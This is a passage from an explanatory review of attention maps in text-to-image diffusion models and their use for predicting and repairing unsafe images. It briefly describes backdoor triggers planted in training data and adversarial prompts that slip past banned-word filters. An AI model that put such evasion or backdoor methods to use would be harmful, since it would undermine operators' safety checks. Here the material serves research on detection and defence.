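# Predicting and repairing safety failures in text-to-image models from their internal text conditioning

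## How a text prompt steers an image and how safety can fail

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Black Forest Labs' FLUX models and the image generator in ChatGPT. People create about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Some of the pictures these models produce are sexual, violent or otherwise unacceptable to whoever runs the model. The usual checks examine either the prompt or the finished picture. While generating the picture, the model computes internal signals that link the words of the prompt to regions of the image. Researchers have tried to use these signals to predict unsafe pictures early and to find where to intervene.

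*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) compares the two main designs of current image generators. Autoregressive models build an image piece by piece from a vocabulary of image tokens, much as a language model writes a sentence. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Reading internal signals requires access to the network, so research on them relies heavily on diffusion models with downloadable weights, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

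### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. Its developers take an image x₀ from the training data, mix it with random noise ε, and train the network to predict the noise from the mixture. In the standard form, which Hua, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention in Diffusion Model*, review, the mixture at noise level t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean image) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. A network that predicts noise well can then run the process in the other direction: start from pure noise, take away a little of what the network predicts to be noise, and repeat.

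*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) divides generation with Stable Diffusion into four stages. First, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Next, a random number generator fills a grid with noise determined by a single number, the seed. A denoising network then processes the grid repeatedly, typically 50 times, with the text vectors as an extra input each time. Finally, a decoder turns the cleaned grid into a picture.

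The grid holds a compressed version of the image, not its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and expand it again. All the denoising happens in the smaller grid, which saves a great deal of computation, and the decoder then produces the image in one pass. An ordinary image classifier cannot process the picture before that pass.

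Text encoders have changed more than the other parts of text-to-image models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL use CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with the language model T5, as *oboro* (2025) describes. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) couples the image network to a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters. *SeFi-Image* (2026) attributes such choices to large language models' better handling of long prompts, counting and spatial relations. A safety detector that reads one encoder's vectors has to be retrained to work with another encoder.

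Newer models also learn a slightly different task, called flow matching. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, describes a straight line between image and noise, z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. The network predicts the direction along that line, ε − x₀, instead of the noise. These models still generate an image from noise in repeated passes, and much of the literature, including *ConceptAttention* (2025), calls them diffusion models too.

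The number of denoising passes varies a lot. Sampling from a flow-matching model usually takes 50 to 250 guided network evaluations, according to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne et al., 2025), but further training can cut the number sharply. Black Forest Labs shows FLUX.2 output at 6, 20 and 50 steps. A warning at step 10 saves four fifths of the denoising in a 50-step run, but a 6-step run would already have finished.

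The text vectors alone steer the image rather weakly, and nearly all systems amplify them with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed it on images generated from a class label, such as a breed of dog. They train one network both with and without the label, by dropping the label at random. In text-to-image models the prompt takes the label's place. At each step of generation the network makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt c and one without it, and the sampler combines them:

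ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the current noisy latent and w sets the strength. Many later papers write the same rule as ε(z) + γ · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)], with γ = 1 + w. Suppose the prediction for one number in the grid is 0.30 with the prompt and 0.20 without it. With w = 6 the sampler uses 7 × 0.30 − 6 × 0.20 = 0.90, which increases the difference from the no-prompt prediction from 0.10 to 0.70. Stronger guidance improves image quality but reduces variety. Guidance is applied outside the attention layers, so changing w doesn't change the attention maps at step 1, where the noise and the prompt are the same. It affects them only from step 2 on, through the altered latent.

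### The cross-attention map

Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net as the denoising network, a design that first shrinks the grid through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. Text enters through cross-attention layers placed along the way. In each such layer the network computes a query vector for every image position, from the features it has built up there so far. For every token of the prompt it computes two vectors: a key, which it compares with the queries, and a value, which holds the content that the token passes on. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, write the operation as

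M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = MV

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of image position and token. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. M is the cross-attention map, and its entry M_ij is the weight of token j at image position i. The output at position i is the average of the value vectors, weighted by row i of M. The network adds this output to the existing features at that position.

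If a prompt has three tokens, "cat", "on" and "grass", with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at one position after the division, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position receives the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its token's weight.

Each token's weight in a heat map depends on the other tokens' scores. If the prompt in this toy example gains a fourth token that also scores 2, the weight of "cat" drops from 0.67 to 0.40, although its score hasn't changed. The map also leaves out the value vectors (V), which affect how much each token contributes to the output. If the value vector for "cat" were a tenth as long as the one for "on", "cat" would contribute less than "on" despite its much larger weight.

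Generating one image produces many cross-attention maps. Every cross-attention layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the operation with their own learned weights, and each head produces a new map at each step. Hertz and colleagues averaged maps to make the familiar pictures in which the bear is highlighted for the word "bear", but their editing method keeps the heads separate. The maps are also coarse. In the SDXL layer that Liu and colleagues plot, the map has 64 × 64 cells for a 1024 × 1024 pixel image, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels.

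### Joint attention in newer models

In the U-Net, the text vectors stay fixed for the whole run, so a given layer uses the same keys and values at every step. Any change in its attention map comes from the image, which supplies the queries. This makes the maps fairly easy to interpret. Esser and colleagues argued that keeping the text vectors fixed is not the best way to build a generator, and replaced the U-Net with a transformer in which text and image tokens share one attention operation, so that information flows both ways. Each kind of token has its own weights, and the two kinds interact only in the attention step. Not all diffusion transformers work this way. PixArt-α, which *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2025) contrasts with Stable Diffusion 3, keeps a separate cross-attention layer.

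FLUX.1's first blocks work like those of Stable Diffusion 3. The model then joins the text and image sequences and runs them through 38 more blocks that use the same weights for both, as Batifol and colleagues describe. Finally, it discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens.

For a 512 × 512 pixel image, FLUX processes 512 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, according to *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The attention matrix is therefore 1,536 × 1,536, with four blocks: text with text, text with image, image with text, and image with image. The block with image queries and text keys does the job of the cross-attention map in older models. Zhang and colleagues call this block "Image-to-Text", after the order of query and key, although the content moves from the text into the image.

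Unlike in cross-attention, each row of the joint matrix sums to 1 over text and image tokens together (*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026). Adding ten image tokens with a score of 1 to the three words of the earlier example lowers the weight of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.19 and the total weight of the three words from 1 to 0.29. The text's total share can therefore differ between positions, heads and steps, which cannot happen in a pure cross-attention layer. Because of this, a threshold on attention weight that works for Stable Diffusion has no fixed meaning in FLUX.

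In multimodal diffusion transformers, the text tokens also take in information from the image as they pass through the layers. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that they come to hold cues about the current state of the picture. By the later layers, the vector in the slot for "cat" encodes more than the word. This may make the picture easier to forecast but a single concept harder to remove cleanly. Zhang and colleagues report that safety methods built on the U-Net's separate cross-attention do not transfer well to these models.

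In editing models, unsafe content can come in through a picture as well as through words. FLUX.1 Kontext, for example, accepts a reference picture along with the prompt and puts the picture's tokens into the same attention operation. This makes three groups of tokens, and *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) counts nine streams of information.

### Failures and filters

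Most of the research on safety failures addresses unsafe content, which has no universal definition. Zhang and colleagues define "risky content" as whatever the model's deployer forbids, and test sexual content, several kinds of harmful content and imitation of protected artistic styles. Liu and colleagues use seven categories: illegal activity, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, harassment and shocking content. A detector's accuracy is always measured against a particular list like these, so figures based on different lists are hard to compare.

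Users sometimes ask for unsafe images, either openly or through an adversarial prompt, whose words look harmless individually but together describe something forbidden. A model can also produce an unsafe image from an innocent prompt, and the same prompt can give safe or unsafe images depending on the seed.

A model may also reproduce a training image almost exactly. The copy can look harmless and still violate the privacy of the person shown or the rights of the photographer. A filter that looks for nudity or blood will let such a copy through.

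To plant a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, an attacker must be able to tamper with the model's training data or weights. The attacker makes the model produce a chosen output when the prompt contains a chosen signal, such as a rare character or an odd phrase. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so routine testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

A model can omit an object, as when a user asks for a cat and a dog and gets only a cat. This is not a safety failure, but researchers test the same kinds of forecast on it. It is a convenient test because anyone can check whether the dog is there, and nobody has to generate or label disturbing pictures.

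Operators mostly rely on two filters to block unsafe content. One is a prompt filter, which checks the text before generation starts, using a list of banned words or a trained classifier. It is fast and takes little compute, but it cannot account for the seed or for how the particular model tends to behave, and rewording the prompt can defeat it. Liu and colleagues tested a list of banned words on three sets of adversarial prompts and measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one. The list scored between 0.18 and 0.33, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. OpenAI's moderation model, using only the text, scored between 0.58 and 0.65, which is better than guessing but too low to rely on.

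An image filter checks the finished picture, which is what the user would receive, and is usually the more accurate of the two filters. But it can't run until the picture has been generated. A full run of SDXL followed by an image check took more than 10 seconds on the single graphics card that Liu and colleagues used, and the operator pays to generate even the pictures it blocks. Both filters also sit outside the model, so anyone who downloads open weights, such as those of FLUX.2 [dev], can run them without either filter. This is part of the appeal of changing the model itself.

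### When a forecast comes, and what it can claim

Studies of early warning differ in how early they are, and the word "before" hides a good deal. Three moments need separating.

Before sampling starts, the system has encoded the prompt and may have picked a seed, but the denoising network has not yet processed the noise. A detector that runs at this point is in effect a better prompt filter, because it uses the encoder's vectors instead of the words. If those vectors are its only input, it must give the same result for a given prompt whatever the seed.

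Cross-attention maps first become available during step 1 of denoising. The formula for them needs Q, which the network computes from the noisy image, and the network does not process a noisy image before that step. Any method that uses these maps must therefore run at least part of one denoising step. Many papers count steps down from T, the noisiest level, to 0, so their step T is step 1 in the order of generation.

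Early signals could be worth reading even though the latent still looks like static to the eye. Liu and colleagues ran the first step with the prompt "A girl is covered with blood in the bathroom" and switched to "A dog is on the grass" from step 2 onward. The finished picture still contained blood. This one illustrated case shows that a single step can have a lasting effect on the image, but not how often that happens.

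After the last step, the image exists, and a system can only detect a failure that has already happened. This also applies to studies that average attention maps over the whole run, because the average is available only after the last step, even though most of the maps were produced earlier. Their results do not show what a detector could have found at step 5.

A study can make three different claims about its signal. The signal *predicts* the outcome if it separates unsafe results from safe ones better than chance on new images. It *affects* the outcome if overwriting it during generation, with the same prompt and seed, changes the picture. It *faithfully explains* the outcome if it reflects the computation that produced the picture, rather than merely looking right to people. Researchers have long argued over whether attention weights meet this last standard.

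None of these claims guarantees another. A detector might predict blood from the attention on "bathroom" only because bathrooms and blood appeared together in its training prompts, in which case reducing that attention would not remove the blood. Conversely, a large enough change to almost any internal signal will alter the image, whether or not that signal was useful as a warning. The prompt switch by Liu and colleagues is evidence about effects, but it changed everything that depends on the prompt at once, including attention weights and value vectors, so it cannot show which of them left the blood in the image.

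## What attention maps show about finished images

In the simplest studies of cross-attention maps, researchers record the maps while a model generates an image, without changing anything, and check whether the map for a word covers the part of the image where the named thing appears. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), the method that later studies usually take as their baseline.

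### How DAAM makes a heat map

A single run leaves thousands of small maps per word, and the layers work at different resolutions. Tang and colleagues enlarge every map to the size of the image, interpolating smoothly between cells, and then add the enlarged maps together:

D_k[x, y] = Σ F_k[x, y], summed over all steps, layers and heads

Here F_k[x, y] is the weight of word k at pixel (x, y) in one enlarged map, and D_k is the finished heat map. To turn it into a mask with sharp edges, they keep only the pixels where

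D_k[x, y] ≥ τ · max(D_k)

with τ set to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. If the hottest pixel has a total of 50 and τ is 0.4, every pixel with at least 20 goes into the mask. The cut-off is a fraction of the map's own maximum, so the mask is never empty, even for a word whose object is missing from the picture.

To test the masks, Tang and colleagues generated 200 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Half the prompts were captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the other half were the same kind of caption with the nouns swapped to give unlikely scenes. Two annotators outlined by hand every object that a noun in the prompt named. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the mask and the outline share divided by the area that either one covers. Two regions of 100 pixels with 60 in common score 60/140, or 43%. These are the mean scores, in percent, on the ordinary captions:

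| Method | 80 common classes | All nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Mask over the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 |
| STEGO, trained without labelled masks | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on labelled masks | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| Mask2Former, trained on the 80 classes | 84.0 | 32.5 |

DAAM did far better than a trivial mask, although nobody had trained Stable Diffusion to outline objects. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that DAAM had one advantage over STEGO, because it received the prompt, which named the objects to find. It scored 60.8 and 58.3 on the swapped nouns, so the maps do not depend on the scene being familiar.

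A word like "running" can't be outlined in an image, so crowd workers rated how well its heat map reflected the word. They rated maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

### Similar nouns and spreading adjectives

Tang and colleagues then used the maps to study two common faults. They generated 1,000 images from prompts that name two things, half with closely related pairs ("a giraffe and a zebra") and half with unrelated pairs ("a cake and a bus"). Both objects appeared in 52% of the images for related pairs and 61% for unrelated ones. The maps of the two words overlapped much more for related pairs, with a mean IoU of 46.7 against 22.9. Of the images with low overlap, 72 to 78% were correct, compared with only 10 to 36% of those with high overlap.

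This looks like a warning signal, but DAAM provides it only after the image is finished. It is also unclear whether the shared attention causes the failure or results from it. If the model draws a single animal, the attention maps for both words may highlight it simply because there is no second animal in the image.

An adjective in a prompt can affect parts of the image outside the object it describes. Across captions from COCO, the adjective's map covered 78% of its noun's map on average, while the noun's map covered only 62% of the adjective's. One would expect the reverse, since a colour or texture should stay within its object. In one example, the prompt described a rusty shovel in a clean shed, but the shed came out dirty. When Tang and colleagues changed "rusty" to "wooden" and held all the cross-attention maps fixed, the shed turned wooden as well. Because the maps were identical,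 the difference must have come from the value vectors, which the heat maps leave out. A monitor that used only attention weights could not have told these images apart.

### What averaging hides

DAAM weights every head and every step equally. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, tried keeping only the heads that respond to the concept in question. They took the scoring method from *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024). While the model generates random images, each head compares its image queries with the keys of 34 words, each representing a different visual concept, such as animals or electronics. The concept with the highest average weight gets a point for that head. The totals over many images and steps show which heads respond most often to which concept.

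Park and colleagues generated 100 pictures of ten animals with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads. They averaged the maps of the 30 heads most relevant to animals and compared the result with masks from Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmentation tool. At the best threshold, the mean IoU was 77.7, compared with 75.4 for DAAM. The 30 least relevant heads scored 61.7.

The gain is small and rather fragile. At the same threshold, the score fell to 70.0 with 20 heads instead of 30, and to 74.1 with 40, both below plain DAAM. Park and colleagues also chose 30 on the same animal benchmark they used to report results. The gap between the most and the least relevant heads is much larger and so more convincing.

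Their most suggestive result is a single example, in which the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" produced both a rodent and a computer mouse. The animal heads highlighted only the rodent, the electronics heads highlighted only the computer mouse, and the average over all heads highlighted both. Many words with an unsafe meaning also have a harmless one, and averaging over all heads would blur the two meanings.

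Attention is even more concentrated in FLUX. In 1,500 prompts about everyday objects, Zhang and colleagues measured each head's attention to the object word at the positions where that attention was strongest, and found that 5% of the heads account for 78.2% of the total. The average in those heads is about 16 times the average over all heads, so a detector that pools all heads heavily dilutes the signal.

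Summing over steps hides the timing, which matters most for an early warning. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, kept the steps apart. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 30 steps on 60 prompts, each with the same 16 seeds, and combined the maps over layers and heads only. For each step they scaled a word's map so that its cells add up to 1 and computed the entropy

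H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of attention in cell i. Attention spread evenly over four cells has an entropy of 1.39, and attention on a single cell has 0. They also measured how much each map changed from one step to the next.

Attention was broad in the early steps, and the maps shifted a good deal. They settled in the middle of the run, and the late steps brought only small refinements. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the late map for "apple" was concentrated on the fruit, while the map for "table" spread over the surface beneath it. The interface divides a run into four phases, which Xiao and Legrady describe as a convention for reading the charts, not a property of the model. They tested one model with one sampler and do not claim the pattern holds for FLUX.

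Other work mostly agrees that early maps are the least precise. *D-Fusion* (2025) describes maps that miss the objects' locations at first, mark them accurately in the middle steps and move to details such as a cat's face near the end. The detector in *SafeCtrl* (2025), a trained attention block, also locates concepts better at later steps. *Diffusion Probe* (2026), however, reports that in FLUX the maps of prominent objects are already sharply localised at high noise. Both findings could hold if a large central object settles early and everything else settles later. That would be a problem for safety, because the unsafe element of a picture is often a detail.

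### Maps in diffusion transformers

In joint attention, the layer matters at least as much as the head. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared attention maps from SDXL, several versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. Maps from the transformers, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, followed the objects more closely than SDXL's, but larger transformers had noisier maps. Shin and colleagues ranked the layers by how well their maps matched automatically generated masks on 100 prompts, and kept the best five for each model. The earliest and latest layers were consistently the noisiest.

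They also found that maps differed between the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3. Maps from the T5 tokens tended to extend to related things, so the map for "blue sky" also highlighted the ocean. A map can therefore highlight something that only shares an attribute with what the word describes.

*Seg4Diff* (2025) finds that the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 3 aligns words with regions best, which fits the range that Shin and colleagues selected. Individual heads in that layer cover different parts of an object, such as a bear's ears or legs, and their average covers the whole bear. Dropping heads, which helped a little in Stable Diffusion 1.4, could therefore remove parts of the object from the mask in Stable Diffusion 3.

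The choice of layers can even reverse a comparison between designs. In *ELBO-T2IAlign*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two models on the photographs of PASCAL VOC, a standard segmentation test. Stable Diffusion 3.5, with all layers averaged, got a mean IoU of 51.2, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, with layers weighted by resolution, got 67.6. On a version of the test without background, *Seg4Diff* reports 86.1 for the best single layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, against 66.4 for an established method based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The newer model contains the spatial information, but a plain average over layers obscures much of it.

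*ConceptAttention* uses attention outputs, the vectors a layer produces by mixing value vectors, instead of attention weights. It adds an extra token to FLUX for each concept, such as "dog" or "sky". These tokens take in information from the image and from each other, but the image and prompt tokens do not attend to them, so the picture stays the same. At each image position, the method takes the dot product of the image's output vector with each concept's output vector, then applies a softmax to give every concept a share of that position. It then averages the shares over ten of the later layers.

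The tests used real photographs. The researchers encoded each photograph, added noise about halfway up the scale, passed it through the model and told the method which classes were present. The mean IoU scores were:

| Test | Raw FLUX attention | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Segmentation, one main object | 59.9 | 71.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, one class per photograph | 54.8 | 76.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, several classes | 27.0 | 51.4 |

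The improvement depends on both letting the concept tokens read from the image and mixing the value vectors. The ImageNet-Segmentation score was about 35 when concept tokens could not read from the image, and about 30 when value vectors were compared directly, without mixing.

Two details make the advantage less clear. Mean average precision, which does not depend on a threshold, is 90.2 on the single-class photographs, against 89.1 for raw attention. Raw attention therefore ranks the pixels almost as well there, and much of its deficit comes from the fixed rule that turns this ranking into a mask. The baseline also pairs text queries with image keys. Shin and colleagues found that pairing image queries with text keys locates objects better in most layers of FLUX, so a baseline built that way might have narrowed the gap.

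*ConceptAttention* can search for concepts that don't occur in the prompt. This may be its more useful property for safety, because an adversarial prompt can avoid naming the forbidden concept. OVAM, an older technique, does something similar for U-Nets by comparing the recorded image queries with keys from a second text, and *BiasMap* (2025) applies it to social bias in generated images.

### What a match with an outline can prove

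A map that agrees with an object's outline is plausible and contains spatial information, but it did not necessarily help produce the object. In *ConceptAttention*, the added tokens are designed to have no influence on the image, and the photographs existed before the model processed them. These tokens still locate objects better than the attention of the real prompt tokens does, so a signal can score well on segmentation without affecting the image.

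Image positions supply the queries, so once something dog-like has formed at a position, its query will tend to match the key for "dog". From then on, the map may reflect where the dog already is instead of helping to create it. Recording the maps is not enough to tell which is happening.

The scores also depend heavily on the test. DAAM's own results, again in mean IoU, range from excellent to nearly useless:

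| Images | Source of the score | DAAM |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, one animal each | Park and colleagues | 75.4 |
| Generated from everyday captions | Tang and colleagues | 64.8 |
| Photographs, one main object | *ConceptAttention* | 64.6 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | Zhou and colleagues | 48.1 |
| ADE20K photographs, 150 classes | Zhou and colleagues | 15.0 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | *ConceptAttention* | 11.0 |

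The two PASCAL VOC rows cover the same 1,449 photographs but use different set-ups. Zhou and colleagues trace the failures to objects that are small, partly hidden or rare in the training data. They showed this with a toy sloth, whose attention map weakened when they shrank the sloth, covered part of it or surrounded it with other objects. A half-hidden knife at the edge of a crowded scene would meet most of these conditions.

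These tests also leave out images where the object is absent, which a safety monitor has to judge correctly. Tang and colleagues outlined only the objects that had appeared, and *ConceptAttention* received the correct classes in advance, so neither test could register a false alarm. *D-Fusion* notes that the map for "cat" lacks a clear highlight when the cat fails to appear, but DAAM's relative threshold would still produce a mask.

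The tests also largely leave out unsafe content. Tang and colleagues filtered out offensive images. *SafeCtrl*, a method built to locate unsafe regions, measured its accuracy on cars, faces and horses because no large collection of unsafe images with outlines is available. The little direct evidence is not encouraging for untuned maps. In an example from *Detect-and-Guide* (2025), the map for nudity spread into the background and highlighted a cat. The map marked the right region only after the researchers optimised the token's vector on a small dataset.

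## Experiments that change attention during generation

To test whether attention helps create an object or merely reflects it, researchers overwrite the attention map during generation, keep the seed fixed and check how the image changes. The first such experiments came from image editing, where changing a lemon cake into a pumpkin cake without altering the rest of the picture requires knowing which internal signal sets the layout.

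### Carrying maps from one image into another

Reusing the seed is not enough to keep a picture stable. When Hertz and colleagues changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" under the same seed, the model produced a completely different composition. Their method, Prompt-to-Prompt, runs both prompts from the same starting noise and copies attention maps from the first run into the second. Each denoising step has four parts:

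1. The model processes the first image with the original prompt, which gives a set of cross-attention maps, M.
2. It processes the second image with the new prompt, which gives another set, M*.
3. An edit rule combines the two sets into M̂.
4. The model processes the second image again with M̂ in place of its own maps. The value vectors still come from the new prompt.

A cross-attention layer in the second run therefore outputs M̂V*, where V* contains the new prompt's value vectors. When M̂ is a copy of M, the layer uses the original image's attention weights to combine content from the new prompt's words.

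To swap a word, as in changing "a big red bicycle" to "a big red car", the method uses the original maps up to a cut-off step s and the new prompt's own maps from then on:

M̂ = M up to step s, and M̂ = M* after it

The later steps are then free to adapt the shape to the new word.

Adding a phrase needs a way to match the two prompts, because "children drawing of a castle next to a river" has tokens that "a castle next to a river" lacks. If token j of the new prompt has a counterpart A(j) in the old one, the method copies that token's map. Otherwise it keeps the new map:

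M̂_ij = M_i,A(j) if token j has a counterpart, and M*_ij if it has none

A user can also make a ball more or less fluffy without changing the prompt, by multiplying the map of "fluffy" by a factor c between −2 and 2:

M̂_ij = c · M_ij for the chosen token, and M_ij for all others

In the earlier toy example, "cat" had a weight of 0.67 at one position. With c = 2, the weight becomes 1.34 and the row adds up to 1.67 instead of 1. A negative c subtracts the word's value vector instead of adding it. The softmax function cannot produce either result, so this rule gives the network weights outside the range used in training.

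In one published example, injecting only the attention map for "butterfly" kept the insect as it was while everything around it changed. In another series, Hertz and colleagues varied the share of steps with injection from 0 to 100%. Without injection, changing one word of the prompt gave an unrelated picture, and the result came closer to the original as they used injection in more steps. With injection at every step, the layout could become too rigid. For example, a prompt that replaced "bicycle" with "car" still produced a bicycle, even though the value vectors had come from the word "car" throughout.

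That failure is the best evidence in the paper that the maps affect the picture, because the copied weights overrode the word, but it is a single example. Hertz and colleagues support their claims almost entirely with pictures and do not report how often an edit succeeds. They tested Google's Imagen and changed only the stage that draws a 64 × 64 pixel image, which further networks then enlarge. They note that the method cannot move an object to another part of the picture.

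### What a map contains besides position

Prompt-to-Prompt suggests that a word's attention map sets where the word acts in the image, while its value vector sets what it adds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about maps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*. If a map contains only positions, it should be impossible to tell from a colour word's map which colour the word names.

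They generated images from prompts such as "a red car" and "a tiger standing in the park", with ten colours, ten animals and 200 seeds for each. They saved the attention maps, averaged them over the denoising steps and trained probes (here, small two-layer networks) to name the colour or the animal from a map. They did the same with self-attention maps, which come from the layers where image positions attend to each other and not to the prompt. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10. These are the ranges for the five animals and five colours that Liu and colleagues show in their main results, each averaged over seven layers:

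| Map given to the probe | Animals | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, the animal or colour word itself | 0.93–0.98 | 0.76–0.93 |
| Cross-attention, the word "car" | not tested | 0.16–0.80 |
| Cross-attention, the word "a" | not tested | 0.00–0.28 |
| Self-attention | 0.36–0.59 | 0.00–0.19 |

The animal scores are less surprising than they look, because a probe could identify a giraffe from its outline even if the map encoded only location. Colour is a better test, since a red car and a blue car have the same outline. The probes still got most colours right, and did the same on a set of twelve more varied prompts.

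A probe can be highly accurate even if the map does not store the colour in a form the model uses. Each colour word has its own key vector, so each may draw a slightly different amount of attention, and a probe can learn those differences. The results on new objects fit this explanation fairly well. When Liu and colleagues trained the probes on cars and tested them on a hundred everyday objects, accuracy fell to about 0.5. That is still far above guessing, so part of the pattern carries over to other objects.

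If a word's attention map identifies the word, a safety detector trained on attention maps can score well by recognising the vocabulary of unsafe prompts, without learning anything about the image that will be generated. It would then work only as a prompt filter. Testing it on one prompt with many seeds would expose the problem, because the words stay the same while the outcome varies.

Liu and colleagues also overwrote the maps by copying the original image's map for the edited word into the new run, varying which layers they replaced. When they replaced all layers, a dog did not turn fully into a rabbit and a black car did not become coral. Both edits worked when they left the maps alone. Copying the maps of unedited words could also spoil the edit. In comparisons with Prompt-to-Prompt, white cars in photographs tended to stay white when that method recoloured them, and sheep that it should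 have turned into leopards or giraffes still looked partly like sheep.

Liu and colleagues explain this by proposing that the maps carry features of the original word, which then leak into the new picture. That is possible, but the formula allows a simpler explanation. Each entry of a map is one number that multiplies a value vector, so a map cannot itself add black to the car, but it can weaken the coral. If "black" needed little attention to colour the car, copying its map gives "coral" just as little, which may be too little to change the colour. On this account, a map sets where and how strongly a word acts, and the right strength differs from word to word. The experiments by Liu and colleagues do not separate the two explanations. Fixing the maps also does not always block an edit, since the shed in the DAAM study changed from dirty to wooden with every cross-attention map held constant.

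### Self-attention and layout

The same experiments cast doubt on the claim that cross-attention sets the layout. When Liu and colleagues replaced only the cross-attention maps, the picture lost its original structure. In one edit, a leopard that replaced a dog looked somewhat like the dog, but the grass behind it changed. In another, a recoloured car lost its shape.

Self-attention maps preserved the layout much better. Replacing them in all 16 layers kept so much of the original structure that the edit failed, while replacing none gave the image that the new prompt would have produced by itself. The best compromise was to replace them in layers 4 to 14, for 40 to 80% of the denoising steps. Liu and colleagues turned this into an editing method, Free-Prompt-Editing, which doesn't change cross-attention or need a prompt for the original image.

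They compared Free-Prompt-Editing with Prompt-to-Prompt on four sets of edits, about 6,350 in all. One of the measures was CLIP directional similarity, which checks whether the picture changed in the same direction as the prompt. Free-Prompt-Editing scored higher on every set, by 0.004 to 0.032 on scores of around 0.25. These differences are mostly small, so the failures in the illustrations probably make cross-attention editing look worse than it is on average.

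The disagreement with Hertz and colleagues may come partly from differences between the models. Besides ordinary cross-attention, Imagen has hybrid layers in which image positions attend to text tokens and to each other at once. Changing the text weights in these layers therefore also intervenes in how image positions relate to each other. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses separate layers for the two kinds of attention.

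Joint attention processes text and image positions together, and editing experiments on models that use it again find the layout in the attention among image positions. Shin and colleagues replaced attention in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 during the first 20% of the steps. Copying the whole attention matrix from the old prompt's run worked when the prompts were similar but caused unwanted changes when they differed a lot, because weights computed for the old prompt's tokens were applied to value vectors from the new prompt. For example, a weight computed for "cat" as the fourth token may be applied to "wooden" if that is the fourth token of the new prompt.

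Shin and colleagues avoided this by copying only the image tokens' queries and keys. This gave nearly the same result as copying only the image-with-image block of the matrix, and it ran faster. They used the block with image queries and text keys mainly as a mask to confine an edit to the right region.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *ConsistEdit* by modifying two existing editors. Under strong settings, the original versions, which also changed text tokens, often failed, while versions that changed only image tokens kept the source picture intact. The researchers then tested different combinations of queries, keys and values. Copying image queries and keys preserved structure, down to the folds in clothing, while still allowing the new prompt to change colour and material. Colours outside the edited region drifted until the researchers also copied the image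 tokens' values. In these models, structure and content are therefore split between image queries and keys and image values, as well as between image and text.

Self-attention also affects details that the prompt leaves open. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) steer these implicit choices by intervening in a few self-attention layers, and report that this reduces bias better than earlier methods. The attention maps for the prompt's words don't show this part of the process.

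### Meaning that leaks between words

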